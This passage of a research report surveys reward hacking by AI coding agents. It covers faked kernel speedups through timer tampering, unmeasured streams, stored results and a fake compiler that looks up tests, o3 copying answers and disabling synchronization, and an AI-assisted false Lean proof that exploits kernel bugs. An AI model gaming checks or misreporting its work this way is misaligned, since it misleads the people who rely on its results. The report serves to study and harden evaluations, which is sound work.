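*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs the new kernel in a complete system for running language models, rather than timing it alone, and measures how long a user waits for the first word of an answer and for each one after it. If the kernel hides work, either the answer is delayed or the system continues with an unfinished result and its accuracy drops. The timer runs in a separate process that the generated code cannot reach. This design closes many loopholes, but it may be too coarse for judging a kernel that accounts for a tiny part of the total running time.

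### Tasks that need no work

Some KernelBench tasks had the same output for every input. One pattern applied a softmax and then took the average. The *n* numbers a softmax produces always sum to 1, so their average is 1/*n*. Another pattern took the average first and applied the softmax to the single remaining number, which always gives 1. A program that returns the constant is correct on every possible input, so no additional test could expose it, and the timer measures its speed accurately.

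The specification is at fault, because the author wanted a fast softmax but the reference program defined a constant. When METR re-evaluated KernelBench, it removed 43 tasks for this and similar reasons, such as outputs that barely varied between random inputs. The Stanford lab repaired most of the flawed tasks and replaced the rest. It kept some unusual operations that METR had flagged, because real programs use them. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) excludes three degenerate tasks from its audit.

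Dozens of tasks were also so small that the few microseconds needed to start any GPU kernel could dominate the measured time. The Stanford lab enlarged them. The ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then took 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013.

The sorting rule places the exploits as follows. The counts come from SOL-ExecBench, whose harness rejected 589 submissions from Nvidia's own agents, 14.5% of the total.

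| What the code did | Repair that would stop it | Place | Flagged in SOL-ExecBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or called a forbidden reference program | Check for forbidden calls | Checker | not listed |
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required | Tighter tolerance | Checker | 259 |
| Returned the reference program's memory | Run the new kernel first | Harness | not listed |
| Replaced the timing functions | Confirm that they are unchanged | Harness | 134 |
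| Worked on an unmeasured stream | Time or forbid other streams | Harness | 100 |
| Returned stored results | New inputs and addresses for each run | Harness | 67 |
| Returned a constant that was always correct | Change the task | Specification | not listed |

If no submission is counted twice, the remaining 29 used rarer tricks, such as moving work to background threads. Most of these tricks are also harness exploits. By this count, about 56% of the flagged submissions exploited the harness and 44% exploited the checker.

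Before release, Nvidia ran its agents on every candidate task and removed those with ambiguities that the agents could exploit, so the count is weak evidence of how exploitable unscreened specifications are. Using lower precision is also less clearly a violation than the others. SOL-ExecBench permits it when the result stays within a tight tolerance, because some tasks do not need full precision.

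The count also depends on the detectors. A language model did part of the screening by reading the code, and it can miss hacks or flag legitimate code. For *KernelBench-Verified*, two language models reviewed 453 kernels that had beaten a stronger baseline and passed a hidden test with four kinds of input. The audit confirmed six hacks among them, a small share (1.3%) that the stricter testing had missed.

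### How a check changed training

Most of these projects describe a trick and its repair but do not measure how the repair affects a model in training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Dr. Kernel*. They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like GPU language, and built an environment called KernelGYM to test them.

An earlier project, AutoTriton, gave zero reward to code without the marker that identifies a Triton kernel. The rule only checked the text for the marker, so a model could write a marked kernel, never call it, and do the computation in PyTorch. Liu and colleagues found cheating in about 10% of the code that AutoTriton's released model wrote for KernelBench's single-operation tasks.

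KernelGYM instead records which Triton kernels run. PyTorch programs have a training mode and an evaluation mode, and one of the fake kernels skipped the real computation in the default training mode. KernelGYM therefore runs and times each submission in both modes, and marks it as incorrect if no Triton kernel runs in either. The reward for a correct kernel is 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. The cap also limits the gain from a timing trick, because a false speedup of 100 earns no more than a real speedup of 3.

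Liu and colleagues trained the 8B model with and without the check and scored both versions by the same standard, which counts cheating as failure. The share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch stopped rising after about 50 training steps without the check, but kept rising and ended higher with it. For the 14B model, trained with the check, the cheating rate fell from about 20% to about 3% on tasks that combine several operations. It was 1.7% on single-operation tasks.

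The comparison between the 8B runs is the better evidence, because only the check differed. It suggests that a model stops learning to write better kernels when it can earn reward by cheating. The fall from 20% to 3% has no matching run without the check, so it does not show how much cheating would have grown without it. Both figures also include only the cheating that Liu and colleagues could detect.

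The model was first trained on examples written by GPT-5, and it already cheated in 20% of its answers when reinforcement learning began. At that rate, a group of 16 answers contains about three cheating ones on average, so reinforcement learning did not depend on finding a rare behavior.

With the check in place, the next easiest way to earn reward was to write a real Triton kernel for a trivial step and leave the rest to PyTorch. Many of the models did this, as Kevin had. In one example the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization" and do not count it as cheating. The code meets the written condition because it runs a Triton kernel and gives the right answer. The failure is in the specification, which did not require a useful speedup.

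They repaired it by adding the share of running time spent in the generated kernels to the reward, and by discarding most training examples in which this share was low. In one example after the change, the generated kernels accounted for 86% of the running time. The full method, which also included a fix for unstable training, raised the share of the 8B model's kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch from 5.6% to 20.0% on the combined tasks.

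Even these speedups depend on the reference program. PyTorch normally runs one operation at a time, but its compiler can combine operations automatically. When the reference was compiled, the share of the 14B model's kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast fell from 25.6% to 1.9%. The shares for leading commercial models also fell, GPT-5's from 28.6% to 3.6%. The original speedups were legitimate, but an engineer could have obtained most of them by switching on the compiler.

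### A 104-fold speedup from a memory error

On 27 January 2026, the company Wafer described a false result that had passed all its defences. According to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), its agent had written a single kernel for three steps of a KernelBench task: multiplication by a large weight matrix, dropout (which sets random entries to zero) and softmax. The harness reported a 104.89-fold speedup on AMD's MI300X chip.

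The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of the chip's fast shared memory, 256 more than the limit. One large array used all 65,536 bytes allowed, and two small ones accounted for the rest. The version of AMD's software that Wafer used started the kernel without reporting the excess, and reads and writes to the small arrays went to memory that had not been set up for them. The kernel returned after 0.020 milliseconds with a meaningless result.

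The checker accepted the result because its tolerance was too large. Each row of the correct output has 16,384 numbers that sum to 1, so they average about 0.00006. The checker allowed an error of 0.001, about 16 times as much. Almost any set of small numbers would have passed, including all zeros. Agarwal and colleagues found the same weakness in another softmax task.

Wafer's staff became suspicious because the speedup was implausible. They retested the kernel with their existing defences, and it passed again. The kernel crashed immediately on a newer version of AMD's software, because that version rejects requests above the memory limit.

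Wafer then added a determinism test, which runs a kernel several times with the same input and random seed and requires bit-identical outputs. The faulty kernel used whatever was in memory beyond its limit, which changed between runs. The defences already ran each kernel several times to compare timings, but discarded the outputs.

The test catches this kernel even on the old software, but it does not fix the tolerance. A kernel that always returned zeros would be consistent and still pass. The test can also reject correct code, since some fast kernels add numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the rounding. By the sorting rule, this was mainly a checker failure. The software update would have stopped this kernel, but measuring the error relative to the size of the correct values would also stop other kernels that return garbage.

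Wafer calls the case reward hacking, although the agent may have left two small arrays out of its count by mistake. Many faulty kernels crash or give visibly wrong answers, and these go unreported. A search for high scores selects kernels that pass and look extremely fast, as this one did.

### The shortest possible running time

The hardware limit would have exposed Wafer's kernel without another run. It depends on the data a program has to move as well as on the arithmetic, and SOL-ExecBench computes the shortest possible running time as

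*T* = max(operations / operations per second, bytes / bytes per second).

It takes the larger of the two because a chip can calculate and move data at the same time.

For Wafer's task the data alone are enough. The weights form a matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers at four bytes each, or about 1.07 billion bytes. The correct answer depends on all of them, so the kernel has to read each one at least once. Nvidia's B200, whose memory is faster than the MI300X's, moves 8 trillion bytes per second. Even at that speed, reading the weights takes

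1.07 billion / 8 trillion = 0.000134 seconds,

or 0.134 milliseconds. The kernel had supposedly finished the whole task in 0.020 milliseconds, less than a sixth of that time.

The limit is reliable only if it counts work that every correct program must do. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, whose entries are zero except along one diagonal. The reference program does the full multiplication, but multiplying each row of the other matrix by a single number gives the same result. Li and colleagues' model found this shortcut and got a genuine 64-fold speedup. Sakana had reported a speedup of about 57-fold for the same kind of operation, and that may also have been genuine.

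A minimum runtime based on the reference program's arithmetic would wrongly rule out this kernel. For two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an H100, that minimum was 0.138 milliseconds. With 16-bit numbers, the shortcut only has to read one matrix and write another, about 67 million bytes in total, which takes 0.020 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35 trillion bytes per second. If a task's output is constant, a correct program does not have to read its input at all. SOL-ExecBench therefore treats a time below the minimum as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation.

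A kernel can also exceed the limit without cheating if its input is still in the chip's cache from an earlier run, because it does not have to fetch that data from main memory. Clearing the cache before each run rules out this explanation.

The larger weakness is that most false speedups leave the measured time above the limit. Wafer's reported figures imply that the PyTorch version took about 2.1 milliseconds, so with a limit of 0.134 milliseconds, the check would have missed any false speedup below about 15x.

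## Experiments and contests that rescore optimized code

People found most of the false speedups described so far by investigating suspicious results. These cases don't show how common false speedups are, because few people inspect results that look normal. To measure that, researchers let an AI system optimize code against a visible evaluation, rescore the finished code with a hidden or stricter one, and calculate how much of the gain disappears.

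### What the subtraction measures

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, applied this design to 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to the core of an operating system. The coding agents could see tests that each covered one feature. The hidden tests mostly combined the same features and were meant to add no requirements beyond the task description. The researchers define the gap as

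gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

One task was to write a C compiler. During one search, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a fake compiler that looked up each visible test program in a table of precomputed outputs. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search picked the fake because it selected programs by their visible score.

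A gap can have several causes. Let *q* be the score that the code deserves on the visible evaluation and *q*′ the score it deserves on the hidden one. Let *w* be the extra score from weak visible tests, and *h* the extra score from a fault that both evaluations share. Then

gap = (*q* + *w* + *h*) − (*q*′ + *h*) = *w* + (*q* − *q*′).

A fault shared by both evaluations doesn't show up in the gap between their scores. Suppose both use a timer that records only a tenth of a new kernel's running time. A kernel that is no faster than the reference program then gets a tenfold speedup in both, so the gap is zero even though the whole gain is false. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, point out that all KernelBench tasks share one harness, so tampering with its timer gives a false speedup on every task. Hidden tasks from the same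 benchmark would not reveal the tampering.

The other term, *q* − *q*′, can be positive without any cheating, because the hidden evaluation may be harder. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. Nobody had optimized this compiler against the visible tests, so it works better as a control than as another example of reward hacking, which is how they treat it. It suggests that about 15 points of the gap on this task can arise without optimization against those tests. The median gap for the autonomous agents was 55 points.

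Changing the hardware can also remove a real speedup. In *KernelBenchX*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written kernels on six Nvidia GPUs. For the median kernel, the speedup on the best GPU was 2.15 times the speedup on the worst, and in the most extreme case it was 21.4 times as high.

What a second evaluation can detect depends on what it changes:

| Change in the second evaluation | Failures it can reveal | Failures it misses |
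|---|---|---|
| New test inputs, same harness | Checker | Faults in the shared harness, a badly specified task |
| The code runs inside a larger program | Checker, some harness and specification failures | Faults that hardly affect the larger program |
| New test inputs, separate harness | Checker and harness | A badly specified task |
| Somebody reads the code | All three | Whatever the reader overlooks |

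*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an independent evaluator, running in an isolated container, recomputes the agent's score on data the agent never had. The agent can read the scoring program in its workspace and, on some tasks, edit it. Tampering with that copy doesn't affect the second score, so a false gain shows up as a difference between the two.

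### Fast kernels that did not speed up training

Before SpecBench, the same team tried rescoring on smaller tasks in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. They tested three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) in five versions of one agent, using 43 KernelBench tasks and 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, which covers problems such as scheduling and packing. They ran each combination of model, version and task three times, with 100 steps per run, for 2,385 runs in total.

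On KernelBench, the visible score was the speedup of the kernel on its own. For the hidden score, the researchers built the kernel into complete AI models and measured how fast the models trained. They labelled a run reward hacking if the visible speedup was above 1 and the hidden speedup was 1 or less, or if the hidden evaluation failed. By this definition, 73.8% of KernelBench runs were reward hacking. On ALE-Bench, where the hidden evaluation used a larger set of test cases, the rate was 46.8%.

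The problem grew with the length of the search. On KernelBench, the share of tasks that improved on the visible score exceeded the share that improved on the hidden score by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The researchers suggest that the early steps capture most of the real gains and that later steps increasingly select kernels that only look fast. The abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, which is hard to reconcile with the 73.8% for finished runs.

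The label also covers honest kernels. If a kernel accounts for a share *f* of the training time and becomes *s* times as fast, training as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

With *f* = 1% and *s* = 2, this is about 1.005. A timing error of just over 0.5% could push the result below 1, and a kernel that was twice as fast would then count as reward hacking.

Chance could also inflate the rate. If every kernel were exactly as fast as the reference program and the timing errors were symmetrical, the best of 100 visible speedup measurements would almost certainly be above 1, while the single hidden measurement would be below 1 half the time. About 50% of runs would then count as reward hacking without any cheating. But chance alone would already produce a gap of about 50 points after 10 steps, so it does not explain the growth from 26.4 to 57.8.

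Training a complete model can expose all three kinds of failure. Work hidden from the kernel's own timer still causes a delay, as in RealisticTritonBench, which exposes a harness failure. A kernel that works only for certain input sizes reveals a checker failure. Some kernels may also lack the gradients a model needs to learn, which is a specification failure if the task description never asked for them. The 73.8% figure does not separate these cases. The ALE-Bench test is narrower because new test cases can reveal only that the visible ones were too few.

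The five agent versions differed in how often the model reviewed its own search for signs of reward hacking. Combined over the three models, the rates were:

| When the model reviewed its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
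| After each improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Each KernelBench rate covers up to 387 runs, so a 17-point difference is too large to dismiss as sampling error. Repeating the whole experiment would show whether the effect is real. Reviewing after each improvement coincided with the lowest rate on KernelBench but the highest on ALE-Bench, so it is not a general remedy.

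*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Across 38 combinations of a kernel and a training setup, the rate of reward hacking fell over a series of agents that had rewritten their own software, even though the score used to select them did not measure cheating. The experiment does not show which rewrites caused the fall.

### Code tuned to the measured settings

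Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tested kernels on their own, so small gains don't disappear in a larger program. The 22 tasks use Metal, Apple's language for GPU code. Ten come from scientific computing (Metal-Sci) and 12 from cryptography (Metal-ZK). Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each tried to improve a starting program over 10 to 15 rounds. In each round the model proposed one new version, and the harness kept it only if it scored higher than the current best.

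The harness measured each kernel in several settings, typically three, which differed in features such as input size. If *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the kernel's speeds in these settings, as fractions of the fastest speed the hardware allows, the score was

(*f*₁ · *f*₂ · … · *f*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

or zero if any output was wrong. After the search, Gallego scored the winning kernel in one more setting that the search had never measured.

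In 53 searches, the winning kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting program in the measured settings. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting, because the kernel either gave a wrong output there or was less than 5% faster.

The kernels could adapt to the measured settings because the harness passed each setting to them as ordinary parameters. One task, a step in certain cryptographic proofs, has a parameter *d*, which was 2 in every measured setting and 3 in the held-out one. Claude added a fast branch for *d* = 2 and left the general code for everything else. The kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the starting program in the measured settings. In the held-out setting its speedup was 0.90, so it took about 11% longer than the starting program.

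The task description forbade fixing such values at compile time. The kernel complied because it read *d* and chose a branch at run time. When Gallego repeated the search, the new kernel had no such branch but showed a similar pattern, with a speedup of 5.3 in the measured settings and 0.89 in the held-out one.

Gallego distinguishes four types of failure:

| Type | What happens | Lost gains | Example (measured speedup, then held-out) |
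|---|---|---|---|
| A: selective tuning | The code is correct everywhere but fast only in the measured settings | 9 | 8.14, then 0.90 |
| B: untested error | Code that no measured setting runs gives wrong answers | 2 | 36.5, then wrong output |
| C: leaked setting | The task description named the held-out setting, and the model wrote a special case for it | 0, counted as successes | 10.4, then 15.7 |
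| D: overfitted method | The code has no special case, but its method suits only the measured data or sizes | 3 | 6.87, then 1.02 |

The other two lost gains were harmless because both the old and the new kernel were already close to the hardware limit in the held-out setting. Without these two, the rate falls to 26%. Adding the four kernels of type C raises it to 34%, but that probably overstates the problem. When Gallego removed the held-out settings from the task descriptions and ran the searches again, the special cases that the leak had prompted disappeared, yet most kernels still sped up the held-out setting. But in one case the held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68, so the leak had hidden a real failure.

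Selective tuning can happen without a deliberate trick, or even a branch. On another task, Claude's rewrite of a shared routine used more of the GPU's registers. The measured setting needed three copies of the routine per thread and ran 2.10 times as fast as before. The held-out setting needed 15 copies, ran out of registers and slowed to 0.34 times its original speed. Claude never mentioned the held-out setting in its reasoning.

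Type B is a checker failure, because more test inputs would have exposed the wrong answers. Types A and D are harder to classify, since the outputs are correct and the times are accurate. This report counts them as checker failures too, because the fix is again to test more settings. Gallego's design cannot detect a timer fault, since both evaluations measure speed the same way.

With 16 failures in 53 searches, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 20% to 44%, even assuming the searches were independent. Gallego used only one chip and normally ran one search per model and task. A language model classified the failures by type, and a second model, without access to the first model's labels, agreed on 15 of 21 cases.

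Gallego also gives a mathematical reason why the visible score becomes unreliable. For a program fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average score on *N* randomly drawn settings exceeds the true average by more than *r* with a probability of at most exp(−2*Nr*²/*B*²), where *B* is the range of possible scores. A search that receives *k* bits of feedback could have arrived at no more than 2^(*k*+1) different programs. Multiplying the two expressions and limiting the result to a probability β gives

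*r* = *B* · √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*N*) ).

With three settings, ten rounds that each reveal only which program was better, and β = 5%, the possible error *r* is 1.33*B*, which is larger than the whole range of scores, so the formula guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1*B* would take about 530 settings, or about 67,000 with the detailed feedback that Gallego's harness gave. These are worst-case limits, and the formula assumes randomly drawn settings, whereas Gallego's were fixed. The formula therefore shows why a held-out test is needed, but it can't be used to predict the size of the false gain.

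A stricter check can also look for errors without running more tests. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes a system that tries to verify that a kernel uses memory safely and that its threads do not interfere with one another. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 improved kernels over eight rounds, and the harness kept the fastest one that passed ordinary tests. The system could verify the final kernel in only 12 of 77 searches.

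The other 65 kernels were not necessarily faulty, since a failed verification does not prove an error. Some errors may also never matter in practice. For example, KernelArmor rejected one kernel with a 6.4-fold speedup because a calculation would overflow when a size parameter reached about 134 million. The method is good at finding checker failures that random tests miss, but it does not check the timer.

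### Cheating by o3 on research tasks

METR's best-known figure on reward hacking, obtained without hidden tests, comes from a 2025 study of OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. According to Zhong and colleagues, METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of the runs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a rate of 0.7% on HCAST, another set of tasks. METR suggests that o3 cheated more often on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, but notes that the RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

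METR looked for unusually high scores on RE-Bench and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. HCAST scores have an upper limit, so METR had another model search the HCAST runs for cheating instead. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs.

METR also compared the two methods on runs from an older model. The model-based method found four cases and the search for high scores found three, with two in common. If the methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five known cases, but with so few cases the estimate could be far off.

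Reading the runs exposed harness failures that a hidden test could have missed. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast GPU kernel, but its code copied the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and switched off the synchronization needed for accurate timing. New inputs in the same harness would not have caught this, because the code could have copied the new answers too.

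The 30.4% figure includes unsuccessful attempts to cheat, so it is not comparable with Gallego's share of lost gains. METR counted attempts to read answers that did not exist, and reasoned that the model had probably learned this behavior from reward hacking in training.

A later reproduction used a RE-Bench task in which o3 had to speed up a training script without changing the resulting model. Another language model judged that o3 had cheated in all 10 runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number to 3 of 10. METR had found that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. The reproduction covers only one task, and its author checked the judge on just a few examples.

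Newer models have replaced o3, but newer studies count different things, so their rates do not show whether cheating has become more common since o3. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Zhong and colleagues told three models from 2026 to look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks that agents solve in a terminal, and at least one model could exploit 323 of them (16%). The 16% figure measures how weak the tasks are, not how often a model cheats when nobody asks it to.

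### Screening a live contest

*KernelBot* is an open online platform for contests in writing fast GPU code. GPU MODE's *kernelbot-data* contains about 110,000 kernels from the first two $100,000 contests for AMD's chips. Anyone can read the evaluation code, so participants can look for weaknesses before submitting.

Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, describe a system that screens the submissions. It combines three checks:

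- fixed rules that search the code for known tricks
- a comparison of the running time with the least time the hardware could need
- a language model that investigates submissions and suggests new rules

When the language model identifies a trick with high confidence, KernelGuard adds a fixed rule for it, so later submissions with the same trick need no resource-intensive investigation. Participants tried tricks such as tampering with the timer and reporting physically impossible speeds.

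In three AMD contests, Baslak and colleagues counted 4,889 hacked submissions among 141,800 (3.45%) before they added KernelGuard and 152 among 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. The whole period lasted 32 days.

The rates may have fallen because KernelGuard discouraged cheating, because participants found tricks it could not detect, or because the mix of contests and participants changed. Each rate counts submissions, so one automated agent that tried the same trick thousands of times could account for much of the first rate.

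The abstract gives no error rates for KernelGuard. If the 152 are all the submissions it flagged, then at most 0.37% of submissions in that period were false alarms. That figure does not limit how many hacks it missed, which the organisers could estimate by checking a random sample of accepted submissions by hand. If they checked 1,000 and found no hacks, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of accepted submissions were hacks. The abstract also does not report results for humans and AI agents separately, so the figures do not show which group cheated more.

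KernelGuard is best suited to finding harness failures. Its hardware-limit check could also catch some checker failures, such as Wafer's false 104-fold speedup. A kernel that is slow or wrong in untested settings would probably pass, because none of the three checks runs the code on new inputs. For a contest, though, a kernel tuned to the published input sizes may be what the organisers want.

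## Deliberate searches for bugs in proof checkers

People have tried to find weak points in proof checkers before cheats exploit them, by telling an AI system to attack the checkers. In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin asked Claude Opus 4.6 to prove "False", a proposition with no valid proof, in two proof assistants, Rocq and Lean.

A proof of False is a convenient target because every theorem follows from False, so a checker that accepts one such proof can be made to accept any statement. False is also too short a statement to get wrong, which rules out a specification failure, so any fault the search finds must be in the checker or the harness.

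### Claude against the proof kernels

Claude used about 72 hours of compute and had hints from experts. It produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, but none that Lean's official proof kernel accepted. It also attacked two independent checkers for Lean, and found two proofs of False that nanoda accepted and one that lean4lean accepted. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, and lean4lean is written in Lean itself.

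The counts of seven and zero do not measure how much safer Lean is than Rocq. The two proof kernels differ in size and history. *Lean4Lean* (2024) says that Lean's designers wanted a "leaner" proof kernel partly because of periodic news of unsoundness in Rocq, where many features interact in complicated ways. Rocq's developers also keep a public list of critical bugs, which shows anyone searching for new ones what kinds of mistakes to look for. Expert hints guide a search in the same way, so the counts partly measure how good the hints were for each system. Several proofs of False can also rest on related mistakes.

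A search that finds no bugs is hard to interpret because it may have missed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hour of searching has a 2% chance of exposing a particular bug. A 72-hour search would have a 0.98^72, or 23%, chance of missing it. If the time were split equally among four checkers, each would get 18 hours, and the chance of missing the bug would be about 70%.

At the time, though, the zero matched a common opinion. In a January 2026 discussion of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a commenter wrote that, as far as they knew, Lean's proof kernel had no known holes. They worried about the rest of Lean, which can run arbitrary code while it processes a file, and attributed this to a lack of effort by Lean's developers rather than any fundamental difficulty. As a precaution, they wrote the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible,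 so that any errors would be random rather than adversarial.

A bug in a second checker does no harm as long as the official proof kernel rejects the same proof, so the three proofs that exploited bugs in nanoda and lean4lean seemed less important. Four months later, somebody got a false proof past both the official kernel and a second checker.

### The first July bug

On 22 July 2026 the Lean project released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the bug with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

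The bug concerned free variables. To check a claim about every number *n*, a proof kernel temporarily introduces a free variable, a symbol for one unspecified number. The symbol has no meaning outside the check, so it must not remain in the finished result. Lean's kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for "opaque" declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. The fix extends the rule to them.

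Triggering this bug requires a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the proof kernel, so an ordinary proof would not do it. A metaprogram is Lean code that runs while Lean processes a file and can build declarations itself. Comparator keeps the metaprogram out of the kernel's process by checking an exported copy of the proof separately, and the bug did not carry over to that copy.

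By the sorting rule this was a checker failure, because the repair had to be made in the proof kernel. But it made little practical difference, since a metaprogram inside the same process could already get a bad theorem accepted in cruder ways, such as the one behind the proof of False that Buzzard posted in 2023.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Three days later a more serious case appeared. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception.

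On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture was false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. De Moura later wrote a postmortem explaining what had gone wrong, and skybrian reproduced long extracts from it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The fault was in how the proof kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its members. For example, a family tree can be defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. This definition is nested because the type occurs inside another type, the list. To process it, the kernel creates an auxiliary type, a version of the list that holds only family trees, and then treats the tree and this list as two types defined together.

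Some types also take a parameter that they never use, called a phantom parameter. For example, a list type might take a number as a label, although nothing in the construction of the list refers to it. When the proof kernel built the special version of such a list, the unused label dropped out. The kernel then checked only the special version, so it never checked that the label was a number. Lean's guarantees hold only if every expression has a valid type, and one expression that breaks this rule was enough to derive False.

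The front end does check these arguments, so Lean would have rejected the definition if it had been written as normal source text. The disproof used metaprogramming to send the definition directly to the proof kernel. De Moura calls the fault an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's underlying theory. Unlike Hulin's bug, it survived the export. According to Lean (2026), it could be exploited even through Comparator.

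Nanoda, an independent checker, did examine the argument that the official proof kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug kept it from rejecting the disproof. A projection is an expression that takes one component out of a structured object, such as the first coordinate of a pair, and names the object's type. Nanoda did not verify that name. The disproof placed an expression that exploited this bug in the argument that the official kernel skipped, so both checkers accepted it.

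This worked only with an old copy of nanoda. Jeremy Chen had reported the projection bug, and the fixed version was out about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so a user with the current nanoda would have been protected. No version of Lean4lean protected against the Lean bug, because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code and had inherited the mistake.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and opened issue #14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. The proof kernel now checks the arguments to phantom parameters. In August the developers also made it check the type name when it compares two projections, a precaution related to the one nanoda had lacked.

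### Did Kumar look for the bug?

Accounts differ on how Kumar found the bug. In one, he went looking for it, or at least knew that the disproof relied on it, and used the disproof as a joke to launch his company. The company builds on Candle, a proof checker that Kumar co-wrote and that has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so an embarrassing failure of an unverified checker was good publicity. In the other account, he obtained an AI-produced disproof and found the bug while examining it.

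The official documents do not show which account is correct. Lean's release notes say that Kumar discovered the bug and Gopinathan reported it. The postmortem says only that the disproof involved AI assistance, though it does give Kumar's view of the suspicious timing of the two bugs. He believed it was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner instead thought that models had recently become strong enough to find this kind of bug, so several discoveries at once were to be expected.

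What the case shows about AI systems depends on what Kumar asked for. If he asked for a bug, the model did what it was told, but if he asked for a proof or disproof of Collatz, the model cheated by attacking the proof kernel and returning a fake that passed two checkers. The structure of the disproof suggests a deliberate search, because two unrelated mistakes had to occur together in one expression, which is hard to achieve without testing against both checkers. It doesn't settle whether Kumar or the model chose to do the testing, since a request for a disproof that passes both checkers could have set off the same search without mentioning bugs.

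### The August repairs

A wider review of the proof kernel followed the Collatz case. OpenAI helped with the review and reported further soundness bugs to the Lean Focused Research Organisation (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, lists 12 related changes, including the two July repairs. For six of them, Lean (2026) states whether they affected people who used Comparator.

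| Change | Classification by Lean | Comparator users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid free variables in opaque declarations (Hulin's bug) | Soundness bug | No |
| Check phantom arguments (the Collatz bug) | Soundness bug | Yes |
| Recognise types that may turn out to be propositions | Soundness bug | Yes |
| Reserve names that the proof kernel uses internally for nested types | Soundness bug | No |
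| Repair the module system, which divides Lean code into separate files | Soundness issue | No |
| Check for free variables in more places | Possible soundness issue | No |
| Six other changes | Hardening, or no known soundness bug | Not stated |

The third row is the most important addition. Lean has special rules for propositions. For example, it treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, but not any two numbers. Whether a type is a proposition depends on its universe level, which can be a formula containing variables. The proof kernel did not recognise some formulas that could evaluate to the level of propositions, so it could apply the wrong rules. This bug also persisted after export to Comparator.

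Even so, a user who ran nanoda as well as Comparator would have been safe from both exported bugs, as long as nanoda had no exploitable bug of its own. Four of the 12 changes explicitly concern inductive types. People trying to verify a Lean proof kernel regard these as one of the hardest areas, and lean4lean's own proof of correctness still had gaps there.

Judging by their numbers, ten of the 12 changes came after the repair of the Collatz bug, so the developers made them in less than two weeks. Claude had found nothing in the same program in March. The release notes do not say when each bug was introduced, so the bugs may have been there all along. The notes also do not say who found each bug, so the share that OpenAI's systems found is unknown. More people were looking for bugs that summer, with stronger models, and they knew where the last one had been, so the August list does not show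 that Lean had become less reliable.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

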